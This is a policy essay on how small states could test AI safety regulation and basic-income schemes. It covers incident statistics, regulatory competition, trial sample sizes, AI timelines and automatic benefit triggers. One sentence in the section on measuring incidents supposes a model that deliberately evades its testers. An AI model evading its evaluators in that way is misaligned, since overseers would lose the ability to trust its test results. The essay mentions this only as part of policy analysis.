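In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI Playbook for Small States at the United Nations. Rwanda, with about 14 million people, is slightly too big to count as a small state here. To compile the playbook, Singapore asked other governments in the Digital Forum of Small States about their difficulties and what had worked, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* lists limited funding, small home markets, poor access to data and a shortage of experts as constraints on small states.

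The playbook is a collection of practices, so it has no participants or results to evaluate. It may still save a ministry with three AI specialists some months of work. It is written for other small countries, and there is little evidence that large ones have used it.

### Why a clean record proves little

A small state that passes strict AI safety rules and then has no disasters usually can't credit the rules, because it would probably have had none without them.

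Suppose that, without any rules, AI causes a serious incident once in every ten million user-years, so ten million people using it for a year would produce one on average. A state with one million users then expects 0.1 incidents a year, or one in ten years. If incidents happen independently of each other, the chance of seeing none when $\lambda$ are expected is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 1$, a state whose rules had no effect would have a 37 per cent chance of a decade without incidents. If the rules halved the risk, the chance would be 61 per cent. After ten years without incidents, someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely should raise the probability that the rules worked from 50 to 62 per cent.

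The table shows how this changes with the number of users. The last column gives the time until a country would expect 20 incidents without rules. At that point, researchers who knew the original rate could distinguish a halving from chance about four times in five.

| Users | No incident in ten years, if rules do nothing | No incident in ten years, if rules halve the risk | Years until 20 expected incidents |
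|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 61% | 200 |
| 5 million | 0.7% | 8% | 40 |
| 50 million | Almost never | Almost never | 4 |
| 200 million | Almost never | Almost never | 1 |

A decade without incidents would give a country with five million users some evidence that its rules work, because it would be very unlikely if the rules did nothing. But even good rules would produce such a decade only 8 per cent of the time. More probably the country would see two or three incidents instead of five, and it would see two or fewer 12 per cent of the time even if the rules did nothing.

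These calculations are generous, because nobody knows the original rate, and it surely changes with each generation of models. Incidents are also not independent. Most countries use the same few models, so one flaw could cause harm in many places at once, whatever the local rules. In the worst incidents, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, a state could follow every rule and still suffer from a failure elsewhere.

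Minor failures are much easier to measure than serious incidents. If there were 500 minor failures for each serious incident, a state with one million users would expect 50 a year, and a fall to 25 would show up within a year. Using minor failures as a proxy for serious ones assumes that the two have similar causes. That is plausible for a hospital system that misreads records, but less so for a model that deliberately evades its testers.

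After Denmark promised in 2001 not to punish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, reports rose from 15 in one year to 980 in the next. The rise came mainly from controllers reporting more of their mistakes, not from flying becoming more dangerous. A rise in reported AI incidents after a new law could likewise be a sign that the law works, at least at first.

Compliance and cost are the easiest to measure. Inspectors can visit a random sample of employers and count how many have tested their AI systems, and companies can record what the tests cost. The Commission estimated that the draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 per cent, as Siegmann and Anderljung note. Invoices from a few hundred Danish companies would probably be better evidence than either estimate,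 and a German ministry could use them with few adjustments.

### Better standards or lighter ones

Some people hope that small states will compete to be trusted. A country with good inspectors could give its companies a reputation that helps them sell abroad, and other governments could copy its standards. Singapore's approach fits this hope fairly well, since global companies have used its tests voluntarily.

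The opposing worry is that small states will compete to be lenient. One AI company with a thousand well-paid staff would be a large gain for Malta but barely noticeable in Germany, so Malta has more reason to offer light rules. Malta's technology regulator also promotes the country as a place to invest. In its 2022 annual report, it describes its goal as working "with" innovative businesses, not "against" them by regulating the technology they want to use.

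Malta's record with cryptocurrency gives some support to both sides. Its reputation for friendly rules attracted Binance, one of the world's largest exchanges, which announced a move to the island in 2018. But in February 2020 Malta's financial regulator declared that Binance had no licence to operate there.

Ireland's experience is more worrying. Its Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, Google and TikTok on behalf of the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin, and critics have long accused it of being slow and lenient. In 2023 it proposed to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, without fining the company. Other European regulators overruled it, and Meta received a €1.2 billion fine. The Irish regulator may have had sound legal reasons, but the case shows why the EU might not want a small country to supervise companies on which that country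 depends. The AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission instead.

For now, both the hope and the worry that lighter rules will draw leading AI developers to small states seem exaggerated. None of them is known to have moved its main research to a small state for this reason. They need investors, specialists and enormous amounts of computing power, and moving wouldn't free them from EU rules on models sold in Europe. But if the lawyers who read the EU exemption for testing before release broadly are right, a company could run risky experiments in a lenient country and apply European rules only to the finished product. A small state that invited such work would put its neighbours at risk as well as itself.

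### Small states acting together

Countries with fewer than ten million people have a combined population of roughly 300 million, about two-thirds of the EU's. If they all asked developers for the same safety documents, refusing them would cost a company much more than refusing Finland alone. Mutual recognition would help too, since a Maltese certificate would have been worth having if fifteen governments had accepted it.

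Small states would also gather evidence faster by acting together. Ten countries with five million users each, recording incidents in the same way, would expect 20 serious ones in four years, while one of them alone would need 40 years. Some countries would have to adopt the rules later than others, though, so that the group could compare results and learn whether the rules work.

Joint testing has already begun on a small scale. In 2024 Singapore became a founding member of an international network of government AI safety institutes that includes the United States, Britain and Japan. In 2025 it led part of an exercise in which several of the institutes tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or could help with fraud. Singapore contributed specialists and languages that the larger members lacked, which gave it influence that doesn't depend on having many customers.

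Common rules would be harder for small states to establish. Many of these states are poor, and their 300 million people spend far less on AI than 300 million Europeans would, so a joint threat to exclude a company would be weaker than one might expect from their population. Their interests differ too, since Ireland hosts large technology companies while Estonia mostly buys from them. A large country could also offer one member a better trade deal for leaving the group.

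The EU has solved part of this problem by making its rules binding on every member. Fifteen of its 27 members are small states, just enough to meet the requirement that 55 per cent of governments support a law. But they have only about 14 per cent of the EU's people, and a law also needs support from governments representing 65 per cent. Small states therefore have to persuade larger countries such as Germany or France before a national safety rule can become a European one.

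## Experiments that small states could usefully run

Trials in small states can give good answers to some of the questions a large government would have when deciding whether to pay its residents an income or regulate AI more strictly. Other questions need a larger country, however carefully a small state runs its trial.

| Question | Can a small state answer it? | Would the answer hold in a larger economy? |
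|---|---|---|
| Do people work less? | Partly. Registers show who works, but only a long trial with taxes covers the whole effect. | Roughly, where wages and existing benefits are similar. |
| Are people healthier and happier? | Yes, and more reliably from health registers than from surveys. | Fairly well in Western Europe. In the United States the payment would relieve more hardship. |
| Can the state deliver the money? | Yes, even with a small trial. | Partly. Rules for parents and people who move abroad carry over, but software does not. |
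| Do rents and prices rise? | Only if it pays whole districts or everyone. | Better for rents than for goods, because a small country imports many of its goods. |
| Do people move there for the money? | Yes, once the payment is permanent. | Only the direction. The same number of newcomers is a smaller share of a large country. |
| Can taxes pay for it? | Yes, if it really collects them. | Roughly for taxes on wages and consumption. Capital leaves a small economy more easily. |
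| Does the spending raise output? | Hardly, because much of it goes on imports. | No. A large economy keeps more of the spending, but its central bank may raise interest rates. |
| Can the state tax AI rents? | Partly, through a levy on sales. | Yes for countries that import AI, such as Germany. The United States can tax the owners directly. |
| Do AI users report incidents? | Yes for routine failures, but serious ones are too rare to count. | Yes for hospitals and employers, much less for the companies that develop the models. |

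Results that depend on individuals or office procedures would apply best elsewhere, but even getting those requires far more participants than most trials have had.

### How many people a trial needs

The 95 per cent interval around the Finnish trial's first-year result ran from 2.3 fewer days of work to 5.4 more. The interval is wide because the 2,000 people who got the money were chosen at random, and a different draw would have produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between draws. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error here was about 2 days.

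Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. The smallest effect they can detect that reliably is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} \approx 2.8 \times 1.98 \approx 5.5 \text{ days}.$$

Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For four estimates in five to pass that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. By this standard, the Finnish trial could reliably detect only effects of about 5.5 days or more, which is 11 per cent of the control group's average of 49. If the true effect was the estimated 1.5 days, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in eight.

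Because the Finnish control group was so large, the standard error depended almost entirely on the number of recipients. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it would take about four times as many recipients.

| Recipients | Standard error | Smallest effect reliably detected | Payments over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0 days | 5.5 days (11%) | €27 million |
| 8,000 | 1.0 day | 2.8 days (6%) | €108 million |
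| 32,000 | 0.5 days | 1.5 days (3%) | €430 million |

The net cost to the state would be lower than the last column shows, because most of the money would replace existing benefits. But 32,000 people is nearly a fifth of the Finnish target group, and at that size recipients would start to compete with the control group for jobs.

Good registers are a cheap substitute for some of the extra recipients that a more precise estimate would require. Verho and colleagues got a standard error of 2.35 days from a plain comparison of the two groups, and 1.98 days after adjusting for people's earlier jobs, education and benefits. Without that adjustment, Kela would have needed about 800 more recipients, costing around €11 million, to get the same precision.

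Results for particular groups are much less precise. Among the quarter of recipients with a foreign mother tongue, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 11 working days or more, assuming that group's days worked varied as much as everyone else's.

The response of people who already have jobs matters most to the cost of a national scheme, but it is also the hardest to study. If their working days vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 60 a year, detecting the 0.2 per cent drop that would cancel the largest Finnish gain would take nearly 200,000 recipients. Enlarging a trial is therefore not a practical way to measure their response.

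### Too few districts

To see whether a payment raises rents or wages, a government has to pay whole districts and compare them with unpaid ones. Each district then counts as roughly one observation, because everyone in it shares the same employers and landlords. If a factory closes in one of three paid districts, the closure affects the comparison even if thousands of people live there.

Suppose a country has six districts and pays three of them. There are 20 ways to choose the three. Even if employment rose more in every paid district than in any unpaid one, that would happen by luck in one draw out of 20. Counting the opposite result, in which all three did worst, makes it two in 20, or 10 per cent. The usual threshold is 5 per cent, so no result from this trial could be statistically significant on such a test.

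The number of districts also limits precision. If employment in districts normally drifts apart by about one percentage point, a trial with six districts can reliably detect only effects of about 3 points or more. A trial with 60 districts can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.7 points.

Small states can divide themselves into smaller units for an experiment, but people in rich countries commute, shop and rent across municipal borders, so money given to one area soon affects the comparison areas. In Kenya, by contrast, most effects stayed within a couple of kilometres, and the researchers had 653 villages. Estonia has only 15 counties, and nearly half of its people live in the one around Tallinn.

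### Longer promises and real taxes

The debate about AI still often draws on short trials, which may understate how people would respond to a permanent payment. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) covers pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year.

A small state could run a longer version of the Kenyan experiment, randomly promising some recipients 15 years of payments and others two years. It could get a first result after about a year, when both groups would have received the same amount, so any difference in how much they worked would come from what they expected to receive later.

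This design is expensive. Detecting a difference of 5.5 days between the two groups would take about 4,000 people in each, because chance would noticeably affect the results of both groups. At €560 a month, the long promise would cost about €400 million in payments and the short one €54 million. The government would also need to put the money in a separate fund at the start, because recipients have little reason to trust a promise that the next parliament can cancel. The trial would not measure any change in wages or social attitudes that would follow if everyone had the same promise.

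Researchers can build a tax into an experiment by reducing the payment as a person earns more. American researchers did this in a series of negative income tax experiments in the 1970s. Verho and colleagues note that these experiments gave several groups different terms. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of having more money from the effect of keeping less of each extra dollar earned. Participants worked less, especially women. But unlike the Finnish payment, these payments added to existing benefits.

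Finland could now repeat this without changing its tax tables, because since 2019 employers have reported wages to a national income register as they pay them. Kela could reduce the payment by 15 cents per euro earned in one group and 25 cents in another, matching the two tax rises that a national scheme might need. At 15 cents, a worker on €2,000 a month would receive €260, so 4,000 such workers would cost about €12.5 million a year.

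People on higher wages would receive nothing, and in a real scheme they would pay more tax than they got back. A trial cannot easily include them, because few would volunteer to pay extra and a law that taxed randomly chosen citizens more would probably be unconstitutional. The trial would therefore not show how the people who fund the scheme respond.

### Districts in random order

A government that intends to pay everyone eventually can draw lots to decide which districts it pays first. Mexico did this in the late 1990s with Progresa, which paid poor families whose children attended school. It started in 320 randomly chosen villages and reached 186 others more than a year later. Politicians find this easier to defend than never paying some districts.

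The random order also helps a country with few districts. Six districts can start one after another in 720 different orders, but there are only 20 ways to choose three of them. A result that fits the actual order much better than the others is therefore less likely to be luck, although one local shock can still distort it.

The payments would be the largest cost, at about €200 million a year for a district with 30,000 adults at the Finnish rate, before any savings on other benefits. The government would have to limit payments to people who lived there before the announcement. Otherwise newcomers would raise rents, and this would be hard to separate from the effect of residents' higher incomes. Residents of later districts might also start spending more before their payments begin. Once the last district starts, no district without payments remains for comparison, so the method is poorly suited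 to measuring effects that take a decade to appear. It also cannot measure the effects of changes that reach every district at once, such as a national tax rise.

### Payments after job loss

A small state could enrol people as employers dismiss them and randomly give half of them extra money for a year. Paying €560 a month to 4,000 people would cost about €27 million. Unlike the American AI Dividend, this trial would have a comparison group.

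Several American proposals would provide such payments without a trial. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of insurance against job disruption from AI. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill from October 2026 includes "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by technology. They could receive up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), which also cites a report that income support could last up to two years.

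If a trial covered only workers displaced by AI, officials would have to decide whether AI caused each dismissal, and employers often cannot say. It would be simpler to enrol everyone who loses a job and use the records afterwards to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Employers might also dismiss people more readily if the state paid dismissed workers well, and researchers would miss this because they would be comparing only people who had already lost their jobs. For now, the trial would also take place in an economy where most dismissed workers find another job.

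### One protocol in several countries

Four small states that each paid 2,000 people on the same terms would together measure the effect as precisely as one trial of 8,000 people. They would also learn how much the effect varies between countries, which a trial in one country can't show. Economists tested an anti-poverty programme of livestock, training and cash this way in six countries, including Ghana and Peru, and published the combined results in 2015.

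If the true effect differs between countries with a standard deviation of 3 days, even a perfect trial in one country would predict the effect in another with a typical error of about 4.2 days. Perfect trials in five countries would reduce that error to about 3.3 days, and no number of trials could bring it below 3. Most of the benefit of adding countries therefore comes from learning how large the error is.

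Each state would pay for its own trial, but they would have to agree on details that governments like to decide for themselves. The payment would have to be worth the same in each country, perhaps set as a share of the median wage, since €560 buys more in Latvia than in Denmark. All the participants would also be small open economies with governments interested in basic income. If Germany differs from all of them in some important way, similar results across the trials would give false confidence that the policy would work the same way there.

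### Choosing what to measure

Epanomeritakis and Viviano have developed a method for deciding what a government's trial should measure when its results will feed into an economic model. In their example of school payments in Kenya, the effect of a national programme depends on how families respond to the attendance condition, how they respond to the money itself, and how wages change. A small trial might measure only one of these, and researchers would take estimates of the other two from Mexico's Progresa programme.

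The researchers do not know how wrong the Mexican numbers are for Kenya, so the method calculates two penalties for each possible trial. One is for imprecision, compared with the most precise design the budget allows. The other is for relying on borrowed numbers that may be biased, compared with the design that relies on them least. The best trial is the one whose larger penalty is smallest, and its two penalties are usually about equal.

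A simplified Finnish version shows why this matters. Suppose the change in hours worked under a national scheme is

$$\Delta H = x + 15y,$$

where $x$ is the response to the payment and $y$ is the response to each percentage point of extra tax. If borrowed evidence gives $x$ as −1 per cent and $y$ as −0.2 per cent, the forecast is a fall of 4 per cent. An error of half in $x$ changes the forecast by half a point, while an error of half in $y$ changes it by 1.5 points. A trial should therefore concentrate on the tax, even if the response to the payment is easier to measure.

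In the Kenyan application, the method was as accurate overall as a standard design with significantly more participants. It requires little beyond the researchers' time. But it takes the model's equations as given and allows only for errors in the numbers, so it would not help if the model wrongly assumed that output depends on human labour. The economists registering their models of the Malawian cash programme in advance will provide a rare test of whether such equations can be trusted.

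### Trials and the pace of AI

Finland's government announced its trial on 29 May 2015. It made the first payments on 9 January 2017 and the last in December 2018. Researchers published first-year results in February 2019, then the main employment paper, which came out as a working paper in March 2021 and in a journal in 2022. A government that announced a similar trial in January 2027 and kept the same pace would make its first payments in August 2028. It would have first-year results in autumn 2030 and the main paper in late 2032.

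Some forecasters expect AI to transform work well before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If these forecasters are right, a trial announced now could start after the technology it was meant to prepare for has arrived.

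The forecast depends heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasts have also moved quickly. In the spring, the lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A government can't time a six-year project to forecasts that shift by a year or more within months.

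Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think society will be transformed more slowly, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, and customers have to accept them. If so, experiment results in 2030 could still be useful. The small job losses so far fit their view better, although they would also fit a forecast that expects the main change in 2027.

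Kapoor and colleagues ask whether slow steps such as drug testing could be made faster, and the same question applies to policy trials. Finland published its first-year results 13 months after the year ended. With monthly wage data and an analysis programmed in advance, researchers could publish such results within weeks. A standing law on experiments would shorten the 19 months before the first payment. The two years of payments are harder to shorten, but researchers can report results during them.

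Starting early has another advantage. If mass displacement began during a trial, the random assignment would still be valid, and researchers could see how people use a payment when jobs are disappearing, which no earlier trial could show.

### Rules that start automatically

A government that can't wait for results can pass a law now that starts payments when labour data cross a threshold. NELP, an American workers' rights group, supports a bill that would add weeks of unemployment benefit automatically. In recent downturns Congress had to create emergency programmes in a hurry because the regular system was too weak, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also proposes automatic support, such as cash, training and wage insurance, to be defined after existing programmes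 work at scale.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many people must lose work before extra benefits begin. *UI section by section summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, describes rules under which people could claim 13 extra weeks of benefit if average unemployment over three months reached 5.5 per cent, or if the national average rose half a percentage point above its lowest three-month level of the past year. Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks at an unemployment rate of 8.5 per cent. Starting from the April 2026 rate of 4.3 per cent, a half-point rise would mean roughly 850,000 more unemployed Americans, and a rise to 8.5 per cent would mean about seven million more.

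A small country would have trouble copying the half-point rule, because its labour surveys are less precise. If the monthly unemployment rate had a standard error of 0.4 points, comparing two three-month averages would show a half-point rise by chance about one time in 16. False alarms would be even more common under Bennet's rule, which compares each average with the lowest of the year. Payroll registers would avoid most of this noise.

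Unemployment may also be the wrong measure for AI displacement, because it doesn't count young people who stay in education when they can't find a first job, or people who take worse jobs. A threshold based on employment among people in their early twenties, in the occupations most exposed to AI, would detect displacement sooner. Finland and Denmark could test such a measure on past data at very little cost.

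A tax can also be designed to start automatically. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports on a bill that would tax AI tokens if AI causes mass unemployment and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure and care work. A small state would learn more by collecting such a tax at a very low rate from the start, because it could see how companies report their sales and whether they pass the cost on to customers.

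An automatic payment can also include an experiment. In 2008 the American government sent stimulus payments in an order based on the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. Economists could therefore measure the effect on spending by comparing people who already had the money with those still waiting. A small state could write the same procedure into its law at almost no cost. The comparison would last only weeks or months, so it would show how people spend the money but not whether they eventually work less.

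### Getting a large government to use the results

Since officials often ignore even their own trials, a small state could improve its chances by involving a larger country before it starts.

Before a Danish trial began, for example, a German ministry could agree with Denmark on which outcomes to measure and which results would justify a German trial. It might decide to run one if employment fell by less than 3 per cent and rents rose by less than 2 per cent. Its officials could also write down what they expected. This would make it harder for them to say afterwards that the result was obvious or that the trial had measured the wrong thing. The Danes would also have to recruit enough people to detect a 3 per cent fall in employment. The agreement would not bind a later minister, and it might matter little if the governing party changed.

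Co-funding would give the larger government a reason to pay attention, and it would cost little compared with the full policy. Paying every German adult €560 a month would cost around €465 billion a year before savings, while a trial with 8,000 recipients would cost €108 million, or about 0.02% of that. The European Union has already helped pay for such research, including a trial of guaranteed incomes in Barcelona from 2017 to 2019. A funder would probably want changes to the design, and the small state might have to put Germany's questions ahead of its own.

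The most persuasive arrangement would be a matching site in the larger country, with the same payment and measurements. Officials there would see results for their own citizens, and some would learn how to run the scheme. But the comparison between countries would be crude, because with 2,000 recipients at each site and the precision of the Finnish trial, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 8 days or more between the two effects.

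A matching site would also need political support. In October 2025 more than three in five Hamburg voters rejected a proposal to pay 2,000 residents a basic income for three years. A ministry might meet less resistance if it changed an existing benefit, for example by letting randomly chosen claimants keep more of what they earn. If the change worked, the staff and software to extend it would already be in place.
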